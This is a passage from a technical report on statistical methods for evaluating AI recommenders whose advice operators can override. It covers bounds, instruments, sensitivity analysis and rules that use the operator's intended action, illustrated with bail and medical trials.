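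Always following the advice is therefore better than having operators work alone, which achieves 0.55, and this holds without any assumption about the overrides. But the analyst can't tell whether it is better than the deployed system, in which operators can override the advice and which achieves 0.69. Of the 100 overridden patients, 40 recovered without treatment. Enforcing the advice could lose all 40 recoveries or add 60 more, so it would change the average by between −0.08 and +0.12. The true change is −0.04.

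Sampling error makes both bounds less certain. With 1,000 patients, the gap of 0.06 between the lower bound and the value of operators alone has a standard error of about 0.031, so the trial would only just establish that following the advice is better.

With random overrides, the same calculation gives bounds of 0.52 and 0.72. This range includes both 0.55 and the deployed value of 0.63, so the analyst couldn't tell whether always following the advice is better or worse than either alternative. The true value of always following it is 0.65 in both versions. The bounds are lower here because the treated patients are a cross-section of the group and recover less often than the healthier patients whom informed operators treat.

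When operators sometimes take the advised action without seeing the advice, the hidden group can narrow the bounds. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1,

$$\max_z P(Y=1, A=R \mid Z=z) \;\le\; E[Y(R)] \;\le\; 1 - \max_z P(Y=0, A=R \mid Z=z).$$

Suppose an AI would approve a certain type of loan application, and a lender randomly assigns these applications to officers who follow either a strict rulebook or a lenient one. Of every 100 applications they receive, the strict officers approve 50, of which 48 are repaid and 2 default. The lenient officers approve 60, of which 45 are repaid and 15 default.

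| Data used | Repayments if the lender approved all 100 |
|---|---|
| Strict officers only | 48 to 98 |
| Lenient officers only | 45 to 85 |
| Both | 48 to 85 |

The analyst takes the lower limit from the strict officers and the upper limit from the lenient ones. Adding the two groups' repayments would be wrong, because the lenient officers might also have approved many of the applicants whom the strict officers approve. D'Amour notes that a common shortcut uses only the group with the highest approval rate, which here would give the wider range of 45 to 85.

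Ben-Michael and colleagues derive similar bounds for the cost of errors. Let *q* be the share of all cases in which the score recommends a signature bond and the person would get into trouble on one. The cost of relying on the score alone, minus the cost of the judge's decisions in group *z*, is

$$(1+\ell)\{q - P(Y=0, A=0 \mid Z=z)\} + \ell\{P(R=1) - P(A=1 \mid Z=z)\}.$$

Only *q* is unknown. It is at least the share of cases in which the score recommended a signature bond, the judge gave one and trouble followed. It is at most the share in which the score recommended a signature bond, minus the share in which the score recommended one, the judge gave one and no trouble followed. The analyst uses whichever group gives the tighter value for each limit.

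The analyst can narrow the bounds further by calculating them separately for each kind of record and then averaging. This requires estimating which group gives the tighter limit for each kind of record, which is difficult when the two limits are nearly equal. Randomizing the display doesn't remove this difficulty, so estimating the bounds requires better models than comparing operators with and without the advice does.

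### The Dane County trial

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the bail trial, which ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. The court had a risk score for every case, and whether the judge saw it was randomized. Ben-Michael and colleagues published their analysis in September 2025. It covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases enrolled. Men made up 79% of this sample. They present the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings.

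The counts in the 2024 preprint show how the judge's decisions compared with the recommendations:

| Recommendation and decision | Hidden (943 cases) | Displayed (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Score cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Score signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Displaying the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). When the judge and the score disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. But the judge gave signature bonds in 705 cases in each group, so displaying the recommendation had almost no effect on how many people received them.

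Displaying the score also had no significant effect on the judge's accuracy. False negatives, false positives and total errors were similar whether or not the judge saw it, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise. They also separated cases where the score recommended cash bail from those where it recommended a signature bond, and found no clear sign that seeing the score helped the judge override it correctly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that an earlier analysis of the trial also found a negligible overall effect, although displaying the score led to more lenient decisions for women.

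The bounds then allowed a comparison between the judge and a court that always followed the score. The published article reports only new crime in its main text, while the preprint also covers missed court dates and new violent crime. For all three outcomes, following the score alone would produce more false positives (unnecessary cash bail) than the judge's decisions. Differences in false negatives were generally not significant.

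| Outcome | Share of cases | Total errors, score alone against judge alone | Judge clearly better if a false positive costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 18% | Unclear | 1.63 false negatives |
| New crime | 25% | Unclear | 1.78 false negatives |
| New violent crime | 5% | Score significantly worse | 0.35 false negatives |

Ben-Michael and colleagues' detailed results show that the score makes significantly more total errors than the judge for violent crime but not for missed court dates, although the preprint's introduction claims both. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better only if unnecessary bail is counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date, so the comparison is undecided when the two are weighted equally. The score was not clearly better for any of the outcomes at any relative weight between 0.01 and 100.

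Much of the score's disadvantage comes from its strictness. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Since only 5% of cases led to a new violent crime, most of the extra bail would be unnecessary by that measure, no matter how well the score ranked people by risk. The formula that turns the score into a recommendation reflects a county's resources and its tolerance of misconduct. A more lenient formula for the same score might do better. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem in their bail study by comparing judges and the algorithm at equal release rates.

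The bail decision also doesn't fully determine whether someone goes free. Some people pay cash bail and leave, while some who are given signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. Some people may therefore behave well after receiving a signature bond only because they are still in jail.

An analyst can also use the trial to evaluate algorithms that the court never used, because the bounds require only that an algorithm's advice can be computed for past cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices, too, would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions. This result is weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable, but an analyst could test them on the same data.

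Finally, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule for when to display the recommendation, among rules that depend consistently on the three risk scores. The rule they found displayed it only for people flagged for violence who also had fairly high scores for missing court and new crime. Compared with never displaying it, this would lower the error rate by about one percentage point. Their rule for when the judge should follow the score was similarly restrictive, because the judge would follow it only where doing so was better even in the worst case the bounds allowed.

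*Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024), by the same team, extends the study to repeat arrests. A person can enter the trial again only after another arrest, and the earlier bail decision may affect whether that happens. The people arrested twice in the displayed group may therefore differ from those arrested twice in the hidden group, even though the display was randomized each time.

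The Utah bail trial is part of the same series of experiments, but Imai and colleagues did not need such bounds there because they had access to everything the judge saw.

### The display as an instrument

A randomized display can also serve as an instrument for the operator's action. Besides the three usual conditions for an instrument, Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen require the instrument to have some chance of taking each value for every record. The trial's design ensures every condition except that the display shifts the action, which depends on the operators. In Dane County the shift was small. Displaying advice to require cash bail made the judge 8.3 percentage points more likely to require it, and displaying advice to give a signature bond made the judge 3.4 points more likely to give one. The ratio estimator would multiply chance variation by about 12 and 29, respectively.

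Even a perfect instrument doesn't identify the value of a rule without another assumption. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen's formula for the value of treating everyone, with a single kind of record, is

$$\frac{E[YA \mid Z=1] - E[YA \mid Z=0]}{p_1 - p_0},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the treatment rates with and without the display. For the value of treating nobody, the analyst replaces *A* with 1 − *A* and reverses the subtraction in the numerator. In the running example with informed overrides, the displayed half has 0.61 treated recoveries per patient and the hidden half has none, so the formula gives 0.61/0.80 = 0.7625.

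| Rule | Estimate, informed overrides | Estimate, random overrides | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.7625 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Treat nobody | 0.5875 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With informed overrides, both estimates are correct for compliers but too high for the whole group. Applying them to everyone requires the stronger assumption mentioned earlier, that private information does not affect how operators respond to the display, but informed overrides always violate this assumption.

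The violation can be seen in the half for which the advice was hidden, where nobody received treatment and the recovery rate was 0.55, not 0.5875. The figure of 0.7625 can't be checked directly in this way. It lies within the bounds of 0.61 and 0.81, but it is higher than anyone could achieve using both the record and the sign.

Choosing the best rule requires only that the response to the display be uncorrelated with the benefit of treatment, but the informed overrides in the running example violate this condition too.

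### Multiply robust estimation

For records of many kinds, Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen construct an estimate of the contrast for each case and use these estimates to learn a rule. In this report's notation, the estimate is

$$\hat C(X) + \frac{2Z-1}{\hat\delta(X)\,\hat f(Z \mid X)}\left[Y - \hat\mu_0(X) - \{A - \hat p_0(X)\}\,\hat C(X)\right].$$

Here $\hat C$ is the modelled contrast, $\hat\delta$ the modelled adherence difference, and $\hat f$ the modelled probability of the observed display status. The terms $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat p_0$ are the predicted outcome and treatment rate when the advice is hidden. The factor 2*Z* − 1 is 1 when the advice is displayed and −1 when it is hidden.

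Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen call the method multiply robust because it finds the best rule in large samples if any of three sets of models is right:

- the display probability and the adherence difference;
- the display probability and the contrast;
- the contrast, the adherence difference, and both predictions for hidden advice.

With a coin flip, the analyst knows the display probability, so it is enough to get either the adherence difference or the contrast right. The corrected estimator of Spicker and colleagues requires both. If $\delta$ is the true adherence difference and $C$ the true contrast, and the zero-covariance condition holds, the bias for a given record is

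$$\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{\hat\delta}\right)(\hat C - C).$$

In the running example with random overrides, suppose the analyst believes the adherence difference is 0.90 when it is actually 0.80. The corrected estimator then gives 0.089 instead of 0.10. The multiply robust estimator gives 0.10 if the contrast model is right, and about 0.094 if that model predicts only 0.05. With informed overrides, however, both estimators converge to 0.175.

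Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen compared their method with two standard ways of learning rules that assume no unmeasured confounding. They ran 500 simulations with 500 people each, then checked how often the learned rules chose the better treatment for new people. These are the results for linear rules:

| Simulated outcome | Outcome weighted learning | Residual weighted learning | Instrument, weighting only | Instrument, multiply robust |
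|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no unmeasured confounding | 88.0% | 90.2% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Linear, unmeasured confounding | 42.0% | 42.9% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Exponential, no unmeasured confounding | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| Exponential, unmeasured confounding | 37.3% | 37.5% | 83.1% | 83.2% |

With unmeasured confounding, the standard methods made worse choices than a coin flip, while the instrument-based methods lost only a few percentage points. But the unmeasured factor in these simulations affected how patients fared, not how much they gained from treatment. The results therefore apply to operators who know which patients are sicker, but do not show how the instrument-based methods would perform with operators who know which patients the treatment would harm.

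### Rules for compliers without data on actions

Under monotonicity, displays and outcomes alone are enough to find the best rule for compliers. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that this rule maximizes

$$E\left[\frac{Y\,1\{Z = d(X)\}}{f(Z \mid X)}\right].$$

This is the ordinary weighted estimate of a rule's value, with the display in place of the treatment. An analyst can therefore use standard software for learning rules by entering the display as the treatment.

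Suppose an AI recommends a drug for both children and adults, and the clinic has no record of who took it. Displaying the advice raises the recovery rate by 0.04 among children and lowers it by 0.03 among adults. Displaying the advice changes only compliers' treatment, so on average the drug must help child compliers and harm adult compliers. The size of these effects remains unknown, because the 0.04 gain could mean that 80% of children are compliers and gain 0.05 on average, or that 10% are compliers and gain 0.40 on average.

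The formula assumes that displaying the advice makes treatment more likely. When the AI advises against treatment, displaying the advice makes treatment less likely, so the analyst has to reverse the conclusion. If displaying advice not to treat improves outcomes, compliers with that record are better off without treatment.

The rule is hard to apply to compliers alone, because the record doesn't show which patients are compliers. The rule is more useful for deciding when to display the advice. In the example, the clinic should display it for children and hide it for adults, provided operators keep responding as they did in the trial. Requiring the drug for all children would also treat those whose operators had overridden the advice, and the trial provides no evidence that they would benefit.

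Without data on actions, the analyst also can't check how strongly the display influences operators.

### Several stages with bounded values

*Estimating and Improving Dynamic Treatment Regimes With a Time-Varying Instrumental Variable* (Chen and Zhang, 2021) extends this approach to several decisions in a row without assuming that compliers resemble everyone else. Like the corrected estimator, this method requires randomizing the display again at each stage.

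Their application concerns premature babies, who may do better in hospitals with high-level intensive care. Mothers who live closer to such a hospital are more likely to give birth there, so the difference in travel time to high-level and low-level units is the instrument. Mothers who moved house between two births give two decisions with different values of the instrument.

Chen and Zhang start at the last stage and calculate a lower and an upper bound on the value of each action. For patients who did not receive the action, they substitute the lowest and highest possible outcomes. In the running example, where outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the bounds for treatment are 0.61 and 0.81. The value of no treatment is exactly 0.55, because nobody in the hidden half received treatment.

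A cautious analyst then compares the lower bounds, an optimistic one compares the upper bounds, and one who wants to minimize the largest possible loss from a wrong choice compares the midpoints. With informed overrides, all three choose treatment, because even its lower bound, 0.61, exceeds 0.55. With random overrides, the bounds for treatment are 0.52 and 0.72, so the cautious analyst withholds it and the other two give it.

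The chosen value becomes the outcome for the previous stage, and the analyst repeats the process, with uncertainty accumulating at each stage. Suppose there are two visits and operators follow displayed advice to treat 80% of the time at each. Suppose also that treatment at the second visit has a value between 0.61 and 0.81 for everyone treated at the first. The value of following the advice at both visits is then at least 0.80 × 0.61 = 0.488 and at most 0.80 × 0.81 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.848. The width of the range has grown from 0.20 to 0.36, and 0.36 is also the share of patients who would have at least one override if the advice were displayed at both visits.

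Chen and Zhang also propose the more modest goal of improving an existing rule without risking a worse one. The analyst changes the rule's action for a given history only if the bounds on the contrast exclude zero. Suppose the existing rule in the single-stage example treats nobody. With informed overrides, the contrast lies between 0.06 and 0.26, so the analyst switches to treating everyone. With random overrides, it lies between −0.03 and 0.17, so the analyst keeps the existing rule, even though treatment would raise recovery by 0.10.

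The guarantee covers only the comparison with the existing rule. When overrides are informed, enforcing the new rule would still be worse than letting operators override the advice.

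## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for private information

Without assumptions about overrides, the followed value in the running example could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.81, so an analyst can't tell whether it is higher or lower than the deployed value of 0.69. The analyst can narrow this range by making assumptions about what operators know. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst repeats the calculation under weaker and stronger assumptions and reports how much private information it would take to change the conclusion.

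### The gap between followed and overridden cases

If the organization randomized the display, the analyst knows that treatment raised recovery by 0.175 on average in followed cases. Let *D* be the gap between this average effect and the average effect that treatment would have had in overridden cases. The overridden fifth of patients would then have gained 0.175 − *D*, so the effect of always following is

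$$0.80 \times 0.175 + 0.20\,(0.175 - D) = 0.175 - 0.20\,D.$$

The corrected estimator is equivalent to setting *D* to zero. The true gap *D* is 0.175 − (−0.20) = 0.375, which gives the true effect of 0.10. At *D* = 0.175, treatment would have no effect on the overridden patients, and the formula gives 0.14, the deployed effect. Full compliance therefore improves on the deployed system only if *D* is below 0.175.

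Beliefs about operators imply limits on *D*. Based on the data alone, the effect of treatment on the overridden patients could be anywhere from −0.40 to +0.60.

| Belief about the overridden patients | *D* | Effect of always following |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.425 to 0.575 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| They would gain no more than followed patients | 0 to 0.575 | 0.06 to 0.175 |
| The same, and they would lose at most 0.25 | 0 to 0.425 | 0.09 to 0.175 |
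| The same, and they would lose nothing | 0 to 0.175 | 0.14 to 0.175 |
| Treatment would harm them on average | 0.175 to 0.575 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

Even the second row's assumption, that operators don't override the patients who would gain most, may not hold. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 69% of the bail judges did worse than random release, and for operators like that *D* could be negative.

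Some overrides are often right and others mistaken. Suppose a share *q* of the overridden patients would lose 0.20 if the advice were followed, like those with the bedside sign, and the rest would gain 0.175, like the followed patients. Then *D* = 0.375*q*, and full compliance helps only if *q* is below 47%. A manager may find it easier to estimate *q* than *D*, for example by asking experts to review a sample of overrides.

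If operators also treat some patients without seeing the advice, *D* becomes the gap between compliers and everyone else, and its multiplier becomes 1 minus the adherence difference. With an adherence difference of 0.08, as in the Utah bail trial, the multiplier is 0.92, so the answer depends almost entirely on the analyst's beliefs about *D*.

Chance adds further uncertainty. With 1,000 patients, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 either side of the estimate for any given *D*.

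### Logs in which every operator saw the advice

Without a hidden half, the analyst doesn't know the 0.175 either. The log shows only that operators followed the advice for 80% of patients, of whom 76.25% recovered. If operators had no private information, the followed value would be 0.7625.

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, relaxes that assumption by degrees. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, define it by a limit on odds. Among patients with the same record, private information may multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most a factor *L*. When the advice is to treat, these are the odds of following it:

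$$\frac{1}{L} \;\le\; \frac{\text{odds}(A = R \mid X, U)}{\text{odds}(A = R \mid X)} \;\le\; L.$$

When *L* is 1, private information makes no difference. To find the interval for *L* = 2 in the running example, let *U* be whether a patient would recover with treatment. Dorn and Guo note that their results still hold if the private information is the potential outcome itself.

1. Of 500 patients, operators followed the advice for 400 and overrode it for 100, so the odds of following are 4 to 1. Among patients who would not recover with treatment, the odds may be anywhere from 2 to 1 up to 8 to 1.
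2. In the followed group, 95 patients did not recover. The overridden group therefore contains between 95/8 = 11.9 and 95/2 = 47.5 patients who would not have recovered with treatment.
3. The other 52.5 to 88.1 overridden patients would have recovered.
4. Adding the 305 followed patients who did recover gives 357.5 to 393.1 recoveries in 500, or a followed value between 0.715 and 0.786.

The same limit applies to patients who would recover with treatment, but at *L* = 2 it is looser and changes nothing.

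The true value, 0.65, lies outside this interval. Only 20 of the 100 overridden patients would have recovered with treatment. Among all patients who would recover with treatment, the odds that the operator followed the advice are 305 to 20, or 15.25, which is 3.8 times the overall odds. The interval first reaches 0.65 when *L* is about 3.8.

| *L* | Followed value, informed overrides | Followed value, random overrides |
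|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.763 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.739 to 0.778 | 0.615 to 0.673 |
| 2 | 0.715 to 0.786 | 0.585 to 0.685 |
| 3 | 0.668 to 0.794 | 0.563 to 0.697 |
| 4 | 0.648 to 0.798 | 0.553 to 0.703 |
| No limit | 0.61 to 0.81 | 0.52 to 0.72 |

With informed overrides, an analyst who settled on *L* = 2 would wrongly conclude that full compliance beats the deployed value of 0.69. The interval no longer supports that conclusion once *L* passes about 2.5. But no value of *L* would support the correct conclusion, that the overrides are worth having, because every interval contains the starting estimate of 0.7625, which is above 0.69. Kallus and Zhou, among others, have used sensitivity models to improve existing rules, but Chen and Zhang point out a similar, general limitation. Such methods cannot improve on the rule that would be best without unmeasured confounding. An analyst who raises *L* may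 find reason to doubt that rule, but can't establish that another is better.

A simpler assumption limits the difference in outcomes directly. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) bounds how far average outcomes may differ between selected and unselected cases with the same record. If the overridden patients' recovery rate with treatment would be *G* lower than the followed patients', the followed value here is 0.7625 − 0.20*G*. A clinician who thinks *G* is at most 0.30 gets a lower limit of 0.7025, which is too high because the true *G* is 0.5625.

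### Sharp and doubly robust intervals

With many kinds of record, the analyst can apply the model to the weights. A followed patient normally has a weight of 1/*e*, where *e* is the probability of following the advice. Under the marginal sensitivity model, the weight can take any value between

$$1 + \frac{1-e}{e}\cdot\frac{1}{L} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + \frac{1-e}{e}\cdot L.$$

In the example, the usual weight is 1.25, and with *L* = 2 it can range from 1.125 to 1.5. An influential method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya searches all weights in this range for the highest and lowest weighted average outcome. Dorn and Guo show that the resulting interval is too wide, because the weights must also average 1/*e* within each kind of record. Ignoring this requirement in the example gives an interval of 0.707 to 0.811. The upper end is impossible, since the followed value would be only 0.81 even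 if every overridden patient recovered.

An interval is sharp if it contains only values that are compatible with both the data and the chosen *L*. Sharpness matters because an analyst with an unnecessarily wide interval may blame private information for uncertainty that comes from the method. For continuous outcomes, Dorn and Guo obtain sharp intervals by estimating a particular quantile of the outcome for each record. In large samples, poor quantile estimates make the interval too wide rather than too narrow. In smaller samples, confidence intervals can still miss the true range too often. In one simulation with 500 cases, nominal 90% confidence intervals covered the true range only 85.4% of the time.

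Dorn and Guo also give a formula for normally distributed outcomes. With *L* = 2, the interval for the average treatment effect extends on each side by about 0.55 times the standard deviation of the outcome left unexplained by the record and the action. An organization can therefore narrow this interval by recording better predictors of the outcome, even if operators don't disclose their reasons.

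Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021) developed the doubly robust version in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*. The analyst still has to choose *L*.

### Choosing *L*

Analysts often compare private information with a recorded variable. In the emergency department described earlier, physicians followed 36.2% of medication alerts overall and 42.9% of those for the most severe patients. Severity thus raised the odds of following from 0.57 to 0.75, a factor of 1.3. An analyst might argue that private information is unlikely to matter more than twice as much as severity on this scale, and set *L* at 2.6.

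This comparison can be misleading for AI advice. The AI has usually taken the recorded variables into account, so operators are more likely to override it because of something the record lacks. In the running example, the bedside sign lowers the odds of following the advice from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16. Operators follow the advice for every patient without the sign, so no finite *L* is large enough for these patients. But if the analyst defines *L* by outcomes, the interval contains the true value at *L* = 3.8, because a patient's outcome is only a rough guide to whether the patient has the sign. An analyst should therefore decide which definition of *L* applies before comparing it with a measured variable.

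The standard model applies one limit, *L*, to everybody, so a small group with strong private information can make any moderate *L* implausible. It also excludes cases where private information makes an action certain. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) uses a version of the model that allows the strength of private information to vary and permits certainty for some of the population.

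Translating *L* into outcomes often helps. In the running example, *L* = 2 means that between 52.5% and 88.1% of the overridden patients would have recovered with treatment, compared with 76.25% of the followed patients. A clinician who thinks operators override mainly when a drug would do harm can see that the true share may be below 52.5%.

Bounds from another source can also serve as a reference for *L*. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a US job-training study that randomized eligibility for training, and examines how large *L* must be before the sensitivity interval becomes more conservative than the bounds from the randomization.

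### Using a randomized display to test *L*

If the organization randomized the display, an analyst can rule out some values of *L*. In the hidden half of the running example, 55% of patients recover without treatment. The displayed half must contain the same share of patients who would recover untreated, or 275 of 500. Only 40 of them are among the overridden patients, so the other 235 must be among the followed. Their odds of being followed are 235 to 40, or 5.9, which is 1.47 times the overall odds, so *L* must be at least 1.47. This minimum reflects only the operators' information about recovery without treatment. Their information about recovery with treatment is stronger, with an *L* of 3.8.

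Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, build a general method on this idea. Randomization makes the average outcome under treatment the same in both groups, apart from chance. For binary outcomes with a single kind of record, the analyst calculates an interval for each group and keeps only the overlap. In their illustrative trial, assignment to treatment raises the share who take it from 30% to 70%. At *L* = 1.6, the intervals for the average treatment effect are:

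| Assumptions | Interval |
|---|---|
| Valid instrument only | −0.118 to 0.482 |
| Limit on *L* only | −0.047 to 0.321 |
| Both | 0.131 to 0.293 |

Only the combined bounds show that the treatment works, and they do so only while *L* is below 3.2. Values of *L* below 1.375 leave no overlap between the bounds, so they are inconsistent with the data if the instrument is valid. In the running example, the method could not narrow the interval for the followed value, because nobody in the hidden half receives treatment.

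Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen applied the method to 22,170 adults in the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which a lottery gave people the chance to apply for Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. They estimated that coverage raised the chance of an emergency department visit. The 95% confidence band excluded zero until *L* was just above 1.60, while the bands from two methods that did not use the lottery reached zero at about 1.38 and 1.49. A test for values of *L* incompatible with the data rejected *L* = 1 but not *L* = 1.1. Such tests need a lot of data. In one simulation with a binary outcome, where *L* = 1 was wrong, the test rejected it 24% of the time with 6,000 people and 71% of the time with 24,000.

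The effect-gap formula is unreliable if the display also affects outcomes in other ways, such as by prompting closer monitoring. Park, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability*, bound the effect of the display on compliers, including any such side effects. They start by assuming principal ignorability, which in the running example would mean that compliers in the hidden half recover at the same rate as everyone else there, 0.55. That gives 0.7625 − 0.55 = 0.2125, the per-protocol estimate. Park and colleagues then let the odds of being a complier vary with the outcome by up to a factor of *L*.

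With *L* = 2, compliers in the hidden half would recover at a rate between 0.50 and 0.611, so the effect on them is between 0.151 and 0.263, a range that includes the true 0.175. With no limit on *L*, the effect is between 0.075 and 0.325. The range narrows as the share of compliers rises, since there are fewer other patients whose outcomes could differ. Park and colleagues also provide doubly robust estimates of the bounds, but these still require the right model of who complies, just as the corrected estimator requires the right adherence model. When they applied the method to the Oregon lottery's effect on mental health, modest departures from principal ignorability made the results compatible with no effect on compliers.

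### Several decisions in a row

Private information matters more when operators can use it repeatedly. Suppose that operators follow the advice 80% of the time at each visit, and that 76.25% of patients recover if their operators follow it throughout. The analyst can apply the four-step calculation to the last visit, then use the resulting limits as the followed group's recovery rates at the visit before. With *L* = 2 at every visit, the interval for the followed value widens quickly:

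| Visits | Followed value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.715 to 0.786 |
| 2 | 0.658 to 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.48 to 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.28 to 0.92 |

If operators had private information at only one of the ten visits, the interval would still be 0.715 to 0.786. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a similar contrast in applications to sepsis care and to a trial for autistic children. Analysts could still tell which policy was better at limits above 5 when confounding affected a single decision, but the results stopped being informative at about 1.5 when it affected every decision.

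An analyst should ask when operators learn private information and when they act on it. If an officer examines a child once and makes routine decisions afterwards, allowing private information to affect every decision would be needlessly pessimistic. But if the officer remembers the examination and acts on it at each visit, an interval that allows private information to affect only one decision would be too narrow.

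### Rules for two active treatments

Some recommenders choose between treatments. Suppose an officer sees a randomly chosen suggestion of either injections or tablets, and can give either one or neither. Because there are two possible suggestions but three possible actions, the analyst cannot work out how many patients are compliers, whose officers would give whichever treatment they saw suggested.

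Pham, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis for constructing optimal regimes in the presence of treatment non-compliance*, address this problem by modelling the probability that a patient is a complier, given the patient's outcome. Among patients who took the treatment assigned to them, the log odds of being a complier are

$$\alpha_0 + \alpha_Y\, Y.$$

The analyst chooses both coefficients, separately for each treatment, because the data cannot determine them. A positive $\alpha_Y$ means that patients with better outcomes are more likely to be compliers. For each choice, the method estimates the best rule for compliers and its value.

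Pham and colleagues applied the method to ENGAGE, a trial for people with alcohol and cocaine dependence. Of 500 people who entered an outpatient programme, 189 attended too few sessions and were eligible for randomization to one of two telephone interventions. One encouraged them to return to the programme, and the other offered a choice of treatments. Adherence was 39% in one group and 44% in the other, so at most 39% of participants could be compliers. The main analysis assumed 30%. Pham and colleagues expected heavier drug users to be less likely to comply, which implies a positive $\alpha_Y$.

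The outcome was 1 for no cocaine use at the end of eight weeks and −1 for any use. With $\alpha_Y$ at 0 for both treatments, the learned rule had an estimated value of 0.47, equivalent to 73.5% of compliers avoiding cocaine. With $\alpha_Y$ at 2 for both, the value was 0.84, or 92%. The method's advantage over an existing instrument-based rule was only 0.02 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, and the standard errors of the values were between 0.11 and 0.16. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which method is better, but it does show that a rule's estimated value can depend strongly on an assumption about who complies.

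In simulations with the correct coefficients, the multiply robust version chose the better treatment for 95% of patients, compared with 73% for the instrument-based method. When the coefficients were wrong, a simpler version that used only weighting fell to nearly 50% in part of the range.

### Advice that operators have not yet seen

An organization may also want to change the recommender's advice. With Zhou's method, described earlier, the analyst has to extrapolate only how operators would respond.

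For example, suppose an AI recommends a drug to patients aged 65 and over, and a clinic considers extending the recommendation to 62-year-olds. Operators give the drug to 80% of 65-year-olds with the advice and to 10% of 62-year-olds without it. If the analyst assumes that the share treated on advice changes by at most 2 percentage points per year of age, operators would treat between 74% and 86% of 62-year-olds on advice. If the drug raises the recovery rate at that age by 0.10, the new advice would raise it by between 0.064 and 0.076 overall. The 0.10 is estimated from the log, so it is reliable only if operators have no private information.

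Zhou applied this approach to pretrial decisions in Cook County, Illinois, where risk scores determine a recommendation about supervised release, which can include electronic monitoring. Zhou searched for simple scorecards that would keep the share of recommendations for strict supervision at about 18%, assuming that judges' responses vary smoothly with the scores. The best scorecard reduced the worst-case gap between demographic groups in how often judges impose supervision from 0.0572 to 0.0246. When Zhou repeated the search allowing for limited private information, with a sensitivity limit of 1.247, the gap was 0.0263. The conclusion therefore holds with a small amount of private information, but judges with as much private information as the operators in the running example would exceed that limit.

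In another of Zhou's case studies, people in San Francisco were randomly assigned to receive text messages reminding them to complete an interview so that they could keep their food assistance. Among white recipients, those who would benefit most from the interview also tended to respond most to the reminder (a rank correlation of 0.68), but the correlation was weaker among nonwhite recipients (0.45). Targeting reminders by their overall effect favoured white recipients, mainly because they responded more and not because they had more to gain. The same distortion appeared in the earlier example of younger and older patients.

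## Using the operator's intended action as an input

In the running example with informed overrides, every patient whose operator overrides the advice has the bedside sign. The override therefore reveals a sign that is missing from the record, and a decision rule that takes the operator's intended action as an input can use this private information.

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024) develop rules of this kind in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*. The extra input is the natural treatment value, which is the treatment the operator would choose if no rule determined it. In ordinary practice, this is the treatment the patient gets. When a rule determines the treatment, someone has to ask the operator for their choice first, for example by asking a doctor, "Would you admit this patient to intensive care?"

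An operator may intend one action before seeing an AI recommender's advice and another afterwards. Here *I* stands for the later intention. In the running example, operators would treat nobody without the advice, so their earlier intention provides no information about the patient, but their later intention reveals the sign.

### The superoptimal rule

For each record and each intention, the superoptimal rule picks the action with the better average outcome:

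$$d^{\text{sup}}(x, i) = \arg\max_{a}\; E[Y(a) \mid X = x,\, I = i].$$

For patients with identical records, a rule that takes the operator's intention as an input has only four options: treat everyone, treat nobody, do what the operator intends, or do the opposite. The table gives the average recovery under each, and adds a third kind of operator, who treats only the patients with the sign.

| Rule | Informed overrides | Random overrides | Operators who treat only patients with the sign |
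|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Treat nobody | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Do what the operator intends | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Do the opposite | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The superoptimal rule picks the best entry in each column. The first two rows are the record-only rules and the third is the operator's own choices, so the superoptimal rule can't do worse than any of them.

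With informed overrides, patients whose operators intend to override recover at a rate of 0.40 untreated and 0.20 treated, so the rule keeps the overrides and achieves an overall recovery rate of 0.69. With random overrides, these patients recover at a rate of 0.55 untreated and 0.65 treated, so the rule ignores the overrides, treats everyone and achieves 0.65. Stensrud and colleagues prove that whenever operators have no private information, the superoptimal rule and the best record-only rule are the same.

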